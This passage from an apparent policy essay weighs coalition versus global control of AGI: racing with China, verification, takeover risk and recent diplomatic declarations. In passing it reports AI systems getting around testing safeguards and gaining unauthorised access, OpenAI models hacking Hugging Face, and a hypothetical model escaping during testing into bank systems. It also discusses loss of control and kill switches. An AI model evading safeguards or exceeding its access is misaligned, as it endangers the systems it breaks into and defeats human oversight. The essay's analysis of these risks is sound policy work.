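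Ding also doubts that a large lead is safer. He cites a model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which teams race to build AI, each knowing only its own ability. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when ability matters little, but less dangerous when it matters a lot. So having fewer close competitors does not always make a race safer. Ding's comparison with electricity is weaker if AI automates AI research, because a project could then pull far ahead before the rest of the economy had adopted much AI. His doubt about whether a lead brings safety applies however fast AI advances.

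### Why exclusion might start a race

This argument predates the current proposals. In 2024 Amodei described an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would gain an advantage by "scaling quickly" and blocking rivals' access to chips, then share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, replied in *The Hopium Wars* that this strategy would virtually guarantee that China did the same, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety.

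Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either finishes. He thinks the race to build AGI is a suicide race because people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it.

How persuasive this is depends on how bad a Chinese-led future would be and how likely racing is to end in a loss of control. Suppose, for illustration, that someone rates a future in which democracies lead and keep control of AGI at 100, one in which China does at 40, and one in which nobody controls it at 0. Suppose also that racing gives democracies an 80% chance of finishing first, while an agreed slowdown gives each side an equal chance and carries a 10% risk of losing control. Racing is then the better choice only if its own risk of losing control is below 28%. For someone who rates a Chinese-led future at 80, that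 threshold falls to 16%. Tegmark considers a loss of control so likely that the rating of a Chinese-led future hardly matters. Someone who thinks it unlikely and fears permanent autocracy can accept his logic and still want to race.

Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific purposes. Governments would set safety standards out of national self-interest, and a company that wanted to build AGI would first have to quantify the risk, as jet engine makers do. The United States and China would then harmonise their rules and strong-arm other countries into following them. He believes that all of humanity should have a say in its future, but under this plan the two strongest countries would write the rules.

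Other critics of racing also focus on China. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) presents America as choosing between a US-led project and a multilateral control regime that includes China, and calls a race to superintelligence self-defeating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. This fits the calculation above, because a government that thought the danger was high enough would prefer an agreed halt even if it cared only about its own citizens.

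Two years after Tegmark's essay, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Tegmark's near-guarantee has not come true so far, although American chip controls have been in force throughout. Rendall and colleagues still think the United States could provoke a race, and describe ways a race could lead to war before anyone built superintelligence. Governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so both sides might expect to win. A weaker nuclear power that was losing ground might also let computers decide when to launch, as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly did.

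Chinese companies have already found ways around exclusion. Anthropic cites a federal case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The case supports the critics' prediction that exclusion leads to theft. But without the controls, Chinese companies could buy the same chips openly and in larger numbers, so the case does not show that the controls backfire. There is no comparable evidence that exclusion leads to sabotage.

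A global body would end the race to build advanced AI only if the United States and China both obeyed it, which is why the 2025 proposal to postpone superintelligence starts with those two countries. Adding Ghana or Brazil might make the rules fairer and easier to enforce, but neither is close to building the most advanced AI, so China's membership matters far more for ending the race than universal membership does.

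### How long is the lead now?

Estimates of China's lag range from about two months to nine, partly because they measure different things. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures the time from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached a given score to when a developer published the weights of a model that matched it. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December Raschka put it 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed. But customers could use Kimi through Moonshot's service on 23 October, 52 days after an American model had reached its level. None of these figures includes models that companies have not made available to the public.

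The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In the first months of 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Dan Wang estimated in November, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, that American laboratories led Chinese ones by six to nine months.

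The gap in hacking ability looks similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with the leading closed models. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute gives a July estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

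Public benchmarks may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months where the test data were public, but by eight to ten months where they were private. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to tests they can see.

The lead in Anthropic's first scenario would therefore be at least about as long as the longest gap since 2023. Chip controls could still produce it. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute and that the gap is widening. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as the United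 States tightens its controls and cracks down on distillation, which is still short of 12 months. The US advantage in compute has so far produced a lead of months, and the claim that tighter controls would extend it to a year or two is still a forecast.

A six-month lead could allow two of MacAskill's three-month pauses, but would then be gone unless the project had found a way to rebuild it. The open-weight gap also limits how long only a few actors have a dangerous ability. Bogaart and colleagues report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A pause by the leading project would not withdraw a model like that once a company had published it.

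### Could one member seize the project?

MacAskill relies mainly on mutual fear to prevent a takeover. Each government would worry that another might use AGI to disempower it, so he expects them all to insist on checks and balances before joining. He adds that few leaders of democracies want to become autocrats, so the median leader in a group is less likely to want to become one than a leader picked at random. But the median leader would have little influence over ordinary decisions, because the United States could make those alone.

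Partners who fear a takeover have a motive to resist it, but they may not have the means. Suppose an American president sent troops into the project's data centres on American soil as soon as the project had built AGI. The United States would nominally hold half the project's chips and its partners the other half, but it could act alone, while up to eight partner governments would have to coordinate. It could also commandeer the commercial chips in its territory. Judging by where chips have gone since 2022, the United States has about four times as much AI compute as all other countries except China combined. The partners would also need a usable copy of the weights and people who knew how to run the system. MacAskill's kill switches and divided key are meant for this situation.

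The partners would not fear each other equally, either. New Zealand has far more to fear from the United States than the United States has from New Zealand. Late in the project, fear might even cause a takeover, because a government that expected a partner to seize the project next month would have a reason to seize it first. The mechanism works best early, while the United States still needs its partners' supplies and they can still refuse to join. Partners should therefore want the physical safeguards installed before the first large training run.

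A global project that included China would give the United States a partner strong enough to resist an American takeover. If China hosted a quarter of the compute and could shut down the rest, an American president would have more reason to hesitate than if a country like New Zealand could only vote against the move. But China's autocratic government could attempt its own takeover, or the two countries could agree to divide control and ignore everyone else. A neutral site such as Singapore, which the MAGIC proposal suggests, would remove the host's advantage but would be hard to defend against a great power.

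Shared control would probably make a takeover harder than a purely American project would, because the conspirators would have to deceive or defeat more people. Whether a global body would be safer than a coalition depends on which countries have the chips and the ability to shut them down. Adding many members with neither would provide little extra protection.

### Deadlock, leaks and a single mistake

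Forethought accepts that an international project would be more bureaucratic than an American one, and that it might fall behind competitors or handle a dangerous system so incompetently that AI took over. Forethought also thinks a UN-led project would be more vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council.

The risk of deadlock depends more on the number of vetoes than on the number of members. Suppose each government independently has a 90% chance of supporting a decision the project needs. If all five permanent members of the Security Council must accept it, the chance that it passes is at most 59%. If the United States and five of its eight partners must agree, as major decisions in Intelsat for AGI would require, the chance is about 90%. A global body that decided by simple majority would almost never deadlock, even with 193 members.

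Deadlock is dangerous only if the project continues until members vote to stop it. Under MacAskill's plan, a model would stay in the laboratory if members could not agree to deploy it, which is usually safer. But the United States would have enough votes to start the next training run alone, so disagreement among the partners would not delay it. A more cautious body would require broad agreement for each new run, at the risk of falling behind an outside competitor.

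More participants could also mean more leaks. If each government that held a usable copy of the weights had a 5% chance of losing it in a given year, nine such governments would have a 37% chance of at least one leak. But a government can vote without holding a copy, so a global body that kept the weights at two secure sites might be less likely to leak them than a coalition that kept them at nine. MacAskill argues that a monopoly would make weights easier to protect, and that government involvement would improve security. A single project, even one with foreign partners, could therefore be safer than several companies guarding their own models.

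A monopoly has a different weakness, because there would be no independent developers who might notice its mistakes. If it used a flawed method to test whether its AI was deceiving people, nobody would have results from a better method to compare. Defenders of a monopoly can reply that each extra developer adds another chance of disaster. If a single failure would be catastrophic and each developer had a 5% chance of causing one, four developers would together have about a 19% chance. A monopoly would have to be almost four times as accident-prone as each of those developers to be worse.

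That calculation applies to failures nobody could undo. For mistakes that people can notice and correct, several independent attempts are better than one. A single project could keep some of that benefit by contracting two companies and having each try to break the other's models. MacAskill's plan allows more than one contractor but does not require it. A global project such as MAGIC would be as much a monopoly as a coalition's project, so the loss of independent attempts is not a reason to prefer either.

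### What rivals would have to check

Any limit on AI development depends on verification, the methods parties use to check that others keep an agreement. Inspectors would first have to know who has the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips, because finding a secret data centre looks difficult. Inspectors are far more likely to notice missing chips if the limit is high, because exceeding it takes more of them. A run of 10^27 operations, the limit in MacAskill's draft, would occupy about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a year if they ran at half their top speed for low-precision arithmetic. At the same speed, a run of 10^24, the limit in the 2025 agreement, would occupy only 32 chips for a year.

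They would next have to find out what the chips were doing. Training a large model requires much faster data exchange between chips than running a finished one. An agreement could limit the speed of the connections between chips, which would leave the chips useful for serving customers but poor for large training runs. Developers could make this limit less effective by learning to train models across many separate sites.

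Inspectors could count every chip and still not know whether a model was safe. To judge that, they could ask each developer for a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks are acceptably low. They might also need automated classifiers to check whether people were using approved models for forbidden purposes, such as AI research. These checks are far more intrusive than counting chips, and a rival would worry that inspectors might steal its methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists several mechanisms that will work when governments need them only if research on them begins early.

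A coalition also needs verification as long as outsiders can train frontier models, and Kimi shows that they can come close. MacAskill's treaty would reward countries that have "verifiably" stayed under the training limit, which requires a way to check. The coalition also has to know how far ahead it is. If its best estimate of the lead were six months but the true figure could be anywhere from two to nine, it could safely pause for only two months. Reliable inspection could narrow that range and allow a longer pause with the same lead.

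Anthropic thinks China would be more willing to cooperate on safety if the United States had a large lead. Ding expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation, especially if verification comes to depend on devices built into chips. American regulators could require such devices in chips China bought from American companies, but not in chips China made itself. Both could be right, because a large lead could give China more reason to negotiate while chip controls left inspectors with fewer ways to verify any agreement.

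A country could join a global body and still cheat. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous programme to develop them. The treaty provided for no inspections that might have uncovered it. China would have more reason to admit inspectors under rules it had helped write than under rules designed to keep it behind, but inspectors would still have to check that it was complying.

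| Danger | Which looks safer | What rests on evidence | What rests on assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | An agreement that binds both the United States and China, if they can reach one; otherwise a coalition | The United States leads by months, and Chinese companies have evaded chip controls | Members would spend a lead on slowing down; further exclusion would provoke China |
| Seizure of power | A coalition over one country alone; unclear between a coalition and a global body | Most AI compute is in the United States | Mutual fear would produce checks that still held once AGI existed |
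| Deadlock | A coalition, if several members of the global body have vetoes | The proposed voting rules | Governments would judge each decision independently |
| Leaks | Whichever gives fewer governments a usable copy | Little | Each extra copy adds a similar risk |
| One uncorrected mistake | Neither | Little | The project could notice the mistake and reverse it |
| Secret training | A global body, if rivals admit inspectors | Countries outside a coalition can train models close to the frontier | Governments would accept inspection more readily under rules they helped write |

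## What have governments agreed so far, and what does the United States accept?

Since August 2025, governments have set up a UN panel on AI, opened talks among all member states and issued two joint statements on frontier models. The US government opposed the panel and did not sign either statement when it was released, but it has opened its own talks with China. None of these efforts creates a joint project, so they are only indirect evidence of whether a coalition or a global body could work. But they show which governments will act together and what they are willing to promise.

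### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings the member states together once a year to discuss it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, promised that every country would now have "a seat at the table of AI".

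That seat does not come with a vote on anything binding. The General Assembly told the panel to inform policy without prescribing it, and the dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs. The Assembly also limited the panel to non-military matters, so the panel cannot properly examine whether one AI project could disarm every other country. That possibility is a large part of why MacAskill and Hadshar care who controls AGI.

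The panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates and serve three-year terms (Euronews, 2026). Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Guterres called the panel the first global and fully independent scientific body of its kind (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before the first dialogue met in Geneva. It warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (United Nations, 2026) and that AI could "cause catastrophic harm" by itself or in the hands of malicious users (UNRIC, *From AI to 'killer robots'*). A full report is due in 2027.

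The United States let the August 2025 resolution pass, but in February 2026 it voted against the panel's membership. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

This complaint is odd because the panel cannot dictate anything. Perhaps American officials expected it to become more powerful, or perhaps they object to discussing AI at the UN at all. Either way, weakening a UN proposal would probably not win their support, since it is hard to think of one much weaker than an advisory panel of scientists.

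Guterres went considerably further on 23 November 2026, when he called on member states at a summit on AI safety in Barbados to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

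A year is enough time to write voluntary guidelines but very little to negotiate a treaty with inspectors. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA, and the agency opened in 1957. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to meet the deadline.

Many of the requests in Barbados were about access to AI. The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed shared regional pools of chips to give countries basic computing power. These pools could conflict with some stricter global designs. At the speeds assumed earlier, a pool of 1,000 H100 chips would take about 12 days to perform 10^24 operations, the threshold above which the 2025 agreement to postpone superintelligence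 would ban a training run. It would take about 32 years to reach the 10^27 operations in MacAskill's draft treaty. So a Caribbean or African government that wanted its own chips might prefer MacAskill's coalition, which would leave it alone, to a stricter global agreement that put inspectors in its only large data centre.

### The call of 21 September

The most ambitious text so far came from national leaders acting outside any formal negotiation. Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, organised *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories observed that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They made three requests:

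- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

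The leaders want companies to make testing mandatory, but companies cannot place a legal duty on themselves, so some government would have to pass a law. The request also covers only testing before deployment, which leaves a loophole for AI research inside a company. MacAskill's draft treaty may leave the same loophole for research inside his project.

The proposed institution would mainly set standards. It could convene states, but the leaders do not propose a voting rule or suggest that it could order anyone to stop. If an American company were training a model that could automate AI research, the institution might call a meeting, but the company could keep training during it. The institution would also need access to the model to learn whether its capabilities had crossed a threshold, and the company or its government could refuse to provide that access.

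Norwegian experts were unimpressed by the call. Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, quotes the AI professor Morten Goodwin as saying it had no real power. That is correct, but the signatories were asking for an institution, and their request could not have that institution's powers. A better criticism is that the word "explore" in the call commits nobody to a date, a budget or a draft.

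### Who signed it

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at launch. Two were Finnish, and Ursula von der Leyen represented the Commission. The 20 countries have about 500 million people, or 6% of humanity. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the list had grown to 21 countries and the Commission a day later. It remained open to others.

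The first list included Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, which are far from being democracies, and Singapore and Türkiye, which V-Dem rates as autocracies that hold elections. Kenya and South Africa also signed, but the United States and China did not. Of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan, only Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands signed.

This mixture suits a call about safety, because the dangers Ryan describes would cross any coalition's borders. The same countries might not stay together for a joint project, because Denmark would have good reasons to refuse the Emirates a vote on how to use AGI. So the list is good evidence that democracies and autocracies can ask for the same inspections, but hardly any evidence that they could own a powerful AI together.

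### Carney's stability body

One of the signatories, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney, has proposed a more specific kind of institution, an international body for technology stability. The idea recalls the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders established in 2009 after the financial crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018.

The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries, including the United States and China, and from the EU. It coordinates standards for banks and other financial firms, checks whether members apply them and publishes the results. It has no treaty and cannot punish anyone. Members mostly comply because they agreed to the standards, and because investors and other regulators notice when they don't.

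An AI body that worked the same way would avoid the two things the United States has objected to most, since it would sit outside the UN and could not overrule a member. But the financial model depends on national regulators who already have power over banks. When the board agrees on how much capital a large bank should hold, a national regulator can make its banks hold it. The United States has no comparable agency for licensing frontier models, although Amodei and others want one. An American official who agreed to a testing standard might have no straightforward way to impose it on OpenAI.

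A stability board also suits problems that build up slowly enough for members to review one another every year or two. That could work for standards on cybersecurity or incident reporting, but it would not let anyone pause a training run at short notice.

### What the Paris signatories promised

Seven weeks after the call, President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and four civil society groups joined them. By the next day, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither list includes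 Google, Meta or any Chinese company.

The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and keep them in a shared public repository. This would let a Kenyan regulator, for example, compare test results from several laboratories even if it could not afford to test a model itself. The governments also promised whistleblowers confidential ways to raise concerns without retaliation.

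Under the Paris declaration, developers are to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". That covers the period when an intelligence explosion would begin, which testing before deployment might miss. But the developer decides when to use the mechanism, so a prime minister who wanted a model shut down would have to ask the company. In MacAskill's plan, the leaders of nine countries would have access to kill switches.

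Other promises have broad exceptions. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company that already admits evaluators on its own terms need not change those terms. The signatories recognise the value of promptly sharing information about serious incidents, but they have agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

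They also commit to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. The authorities with the most power over OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and the US government did not sign. The declaration therefore does not give France or Japan any new authority over the companies most likely to build AGI.

Only some of the published versions mention verification, which matters to anyone who wants inspections. In the Canadian text, the signatories want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification", but only when describing what participants agreed was urgent. None of the commitments that follow creates a way to verify anything.

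*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint by the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks enforcement power. It does, but the signatures are still informative. Britain signed although the United States did not, whereas both had refused to sign a declaration on AI at an earlier Paris summit in February 2025. Foreign governments also got promises directly from American companies without the American government taking part.

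The company can keep those promises only if the US government lets it. If the government cited national security and told OpenAI not to share an incident report with Norway, OpenAI would almost certainly obey. The government showed its power over these companies in 2026, when it suspended two of Anthropic's models.

### What the United States refuses

On 22 September, the day after the leaders' call, President Trump used his speech to the General Assembly to reject any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, but his account fits earlier statements by American officials. A year before, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts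 by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

American companies have taken a different position from their government. The day after Trump's speech, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. None of these requires a body that can overrule the United States, so the companies and the government may disagree less than the speech and the briefing suggest.

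On 29 September Trump had leading AI executives sign voluntary commitments at the White House. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the agreement as focused mainly on self-regulation. The Paris declaration also relies on companies to keep voluntary promises, so a preference for voluntary over binding rules does not explain why the United States embraced the White House agreement but stayed out of the Paris declaration. The clearest difference is that foreign governments are parties to the Paris declaration, while the companies at the White House made their promises only to their own government.

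The United States does accept some international arrangements. In his 2025 speech to the General Assembly, Trump proposed an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive part. The United States also helped found the network of government testing institutes that the Paris signatories want to use for comparing evaluations. In December 2025 it began assembling Pax Silica, a group of countries that work together to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. This is the closest the administration has come to building a coalition, but members have no vote on what American companies train, and they include the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which are not democracies.

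The American position has changed since the Biden administration and could change again. Under President Biden, the United States signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, as did China. In 2024 the United States sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a government that expected AGI in the 2030s could reasonably wait for the next president. On the shorter timelines that Amodei and others expect, it would have to deal with the Trump administration.

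But Biden's record does not show that a Democratic president would accept shared control. The Bletchley Declaration and the 2024 resolution were statements of principle, and neither let another country block an American decision. Biden was much friendlier than Trump to international discussion of AI, but nobody asked him to give up a majority of the votes or give a foreign leader a kill switch.

### The talks with China

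Trump's government has discussed AI with China, which plans for a coalition of democracies usually treat as the main adversary. After a summit in September 2026, the administration announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement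 released after the talks included that agreement.

The missing text matters because "involved" could describe an officer who approves each strike or one who only switched the system on last month. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That understanding was much narrower, but the White House put it in writing, so people can quote it to both governments.

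An incident channel is also modest, though it could prevent a war. Suppose a Chinese company's model escaped during testing and broke into the computers of American banks. American officials might not be able to tell whether it was an accident or an attack. If Chinese officials called at once, explained what had happened and shared technical details, the United States would be less likely to retaliate. The channel would not slow the project that produced the model, and it would work only if each side believed the other.

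None of the countries that signed the September call is part of this dialogue. If the United States and China did agree on limits, the result would look most like the Executive Council in the 2025 proposal to postpone superintelligence, where two governments write the rules and the others decide whether to accept them.

### What the record means for a coalition

| Arrangement | United States | China | Autocracies taking part | Most it can do now |
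|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | Voted against the panel's membership | Voted for it | Many | Publish evidence and host discussions |
| September call | Not on the first list | Not on the first list | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, the UAE and others | Ask UN members to explore an institution |
| Paris declaration | Three leading companies signed, but not the government | Absent | Bahrain | Compare test results and share warnings |
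| White House commitments | Host | No part | None | Rely on companies to keep their promises |
| US–China dialogue | Member | Member | China | Exchange warnings about incidents |

The United States has voted against a UN panel and never against a coalition, but this should give supporters of a coalition little reassurance, because none of these texts offered one. We can say with confidence only that the arrangements the United States has accepted leave it free to do as it likes. Amodei's coalition, as far as he has described it, would also leave it that freedom, so it fits American behaviour much better than MacAskill's plan does. MacAskill's plan would restrict the United States if the final treaty kept the rule that six of nine founders must approve major decisions.

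One could reasonably reply on MacAskill's behalf that the United States lost nothing by refusing the UN panel, which offered it nothing it wanted. A coalition project would offer money for larger training runs, cooperation from countries that control parts of the chip supply, and a better chance of staying ahead of China. The United States could therefore accept a coalition that demanded more of it than the panel did, because it would also gain more. Nobody has tested this, and the answer depends a good deal on how much the United States needs from its partners.

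The record gives less support to the idea that democracies form a natural bloc on AI. When Norway and Finland sought signatures, they accepted them from Gulf monarchies. The United States did the same to secure supply chains, and it turned to China to reduce the danger of accidents. Governments seem to choose their partners to suit the problem. Democracy could still be a reasonable condition for joint control of AGI, where the partners' politics would matter far more than in an exchange of incident reports. But someone would have to build the coalition of democracies almost from nothing.

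### Whether a crisis would change this

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns people who want inclusive global governance of AI that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore.

Governments have reached agreements quickly after past crises, but those agreements were narrow. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was followed within a year by a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions, on giving early notice of a nuclear accident and on helping the countries affected. They created the Financial Stability Board after the crash of 2008. However, no government handed control of its reactors to an international body after Chernobyl, and governments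 did not adopt binding rules on reactor safety until 1994.

AI already had a small crisis in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and the September call refers to incidents of that kind. Within about three months of the hack, more than 20 governments had asked for an international institution, and the United States had collected voluntary promises from its companies and agreed with China on a way to report incidents. The hack did not necessarily cause all of this, but if it had an effect, it pushed the middle powers towards a new institution and the United States towards arrangements that leave its freedom intact. A larger incident of the same kind might only produce more of both responses.

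A worse disaster could change American politics in a way the hack did not, but it could also push the United States away from cooperation. If a model built by a Chinese company killed thousands of Americans, Congress might well want to develop AI faster or attack the data centres that ran the model. If an American model did it, the government might take over the company and run the project alone. Chernobyl made cooperation easier partly because everyone could see whose reactor had failed and nobody gained from the failure. An AI accident might be harder to trace, and every government might want the model that caused it.

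The largest problem with waiting for a crisis is that it could come too late. People who worry about an intelligence explosion fear that the first clear sign of danger could be an AI that nobody can control, or a project so far ahead that it no longer needs anyone's agreement. In either case, governments would not have five months for a conference. So even if Chatham House is right about the politics, its point may be a poor basis for a plan.

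Texts that currently have no force may still be useful after a disaster. Governments adopted the Chernobyl conventions quickly partly because IAEA experts had already written guidelines on the same subjects, which had attracted little interest before the accident. If someone wrote a detailed design for the institution in the September call, it could serve the same purpose. At the moment, a government that wanted to create the institution the week after a disaster would find only one sentence about what it should do and nothing about who would vote in it.

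### The G20 in 2027

Britain will have a chance to produce something more detailed when it chairs the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. It wants to bring international AI standards to the group, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Three days after signing in Paris, it also issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers AI security and international governance.

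The G20 has some advantages as a forum for governing AI. It includes the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, along with India, Russia, the European Union and the African Union, and it doesn't need 193 governments to agree. American officials could take part without conceding that AI is the UN's business. G20 leaders also created the Financial Stability Board, which makes the group an obvious place for Carney's proposal.

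The G20 cannot write binding rules, and its leaders normally act by consensus, so the United States could block a joint text. But in November 2025, leaders in Johannesburg adopted a declaration even though the United States boycotted the summit and objected. Britain could try to get a standard for testing frontier models adopted the same way. The standard might then bind many governments politically, but hardly any of the companies it was written for would be based in the countries that had agreed to it.

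## How much bargaining power do other countries have over the United States?

Whether the United States would share control of AGI depends largely on what it could get by refusing, which economists call its *outside option*. Someone selling a house who already has an offer of £300,000 will not accept £280,000 from you. You have to offer more or make the other offer worse. Similarly, governments that want a say in an American AGI project can offer inducements to make a shared project more attractive to the United States, or use threats to make going alone less attractive.

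A threat works only if the United States believes it, and few people will believe a threat if carrying it out would hurt the country making it more than it would hurt the United States. The United States can also retaliate, which would leave the other country worse off if negotiations failed. A cut-off that takes two years to have an effect is not much use against a project expected to finish in one.

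### What the United States holds

American buyers take most of the world's new AI compute, and their share is rising. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports an estimate that they took 78% in the first half of 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

These companies also have far more money to spend than any likely partner. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the five companies' capital spending for 2026 at more than $700 billion, much of it on AI. In July the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven large AI computing centres, backed by up to €10 billion of public money. American companies also design most of the chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute,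 and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.

Export controls let the US government use these advantages against other countries. Under its *foreign direct product rule*, it claims control over goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology or software. Since 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, suppliers anywhere in the world have also needed an American licence for advanced AI chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies based in China. The threshold for significant compute is low, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing controls by renting chips in third countries.

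The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. So an American company can equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian company can. If a global body put its laboratory in Singapore, as the MAGIC proposal suggests, it would probably need American permission to buy advanced chips.

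The US government can cut off access to finished models even faster. It ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone in June 2026.

Finally, America's partners depend on it for their defence. Seven of the eight countries that MacAskill wants as co-founders have an American defence guarantee. The exception is New Zealand, to which the United States suspended its obligations in 1986. An American president might be able to influence the negotiations with a few remarks casting doubt on a guarantee, without withdrawing it.

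### Dutch lithography machines

The Netherlands looks like the country best placed to bargain, because the Dutch company ASML makes all the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest features on advanced chips. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, who previously led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested whether this gave the Dutch government any influence over the United States. Dylan interviewed senior former officials from both governments about their negotiations between 2022 and 2024. The two governments disagreed over an older type of ASML machine that China was buying in large numbers.

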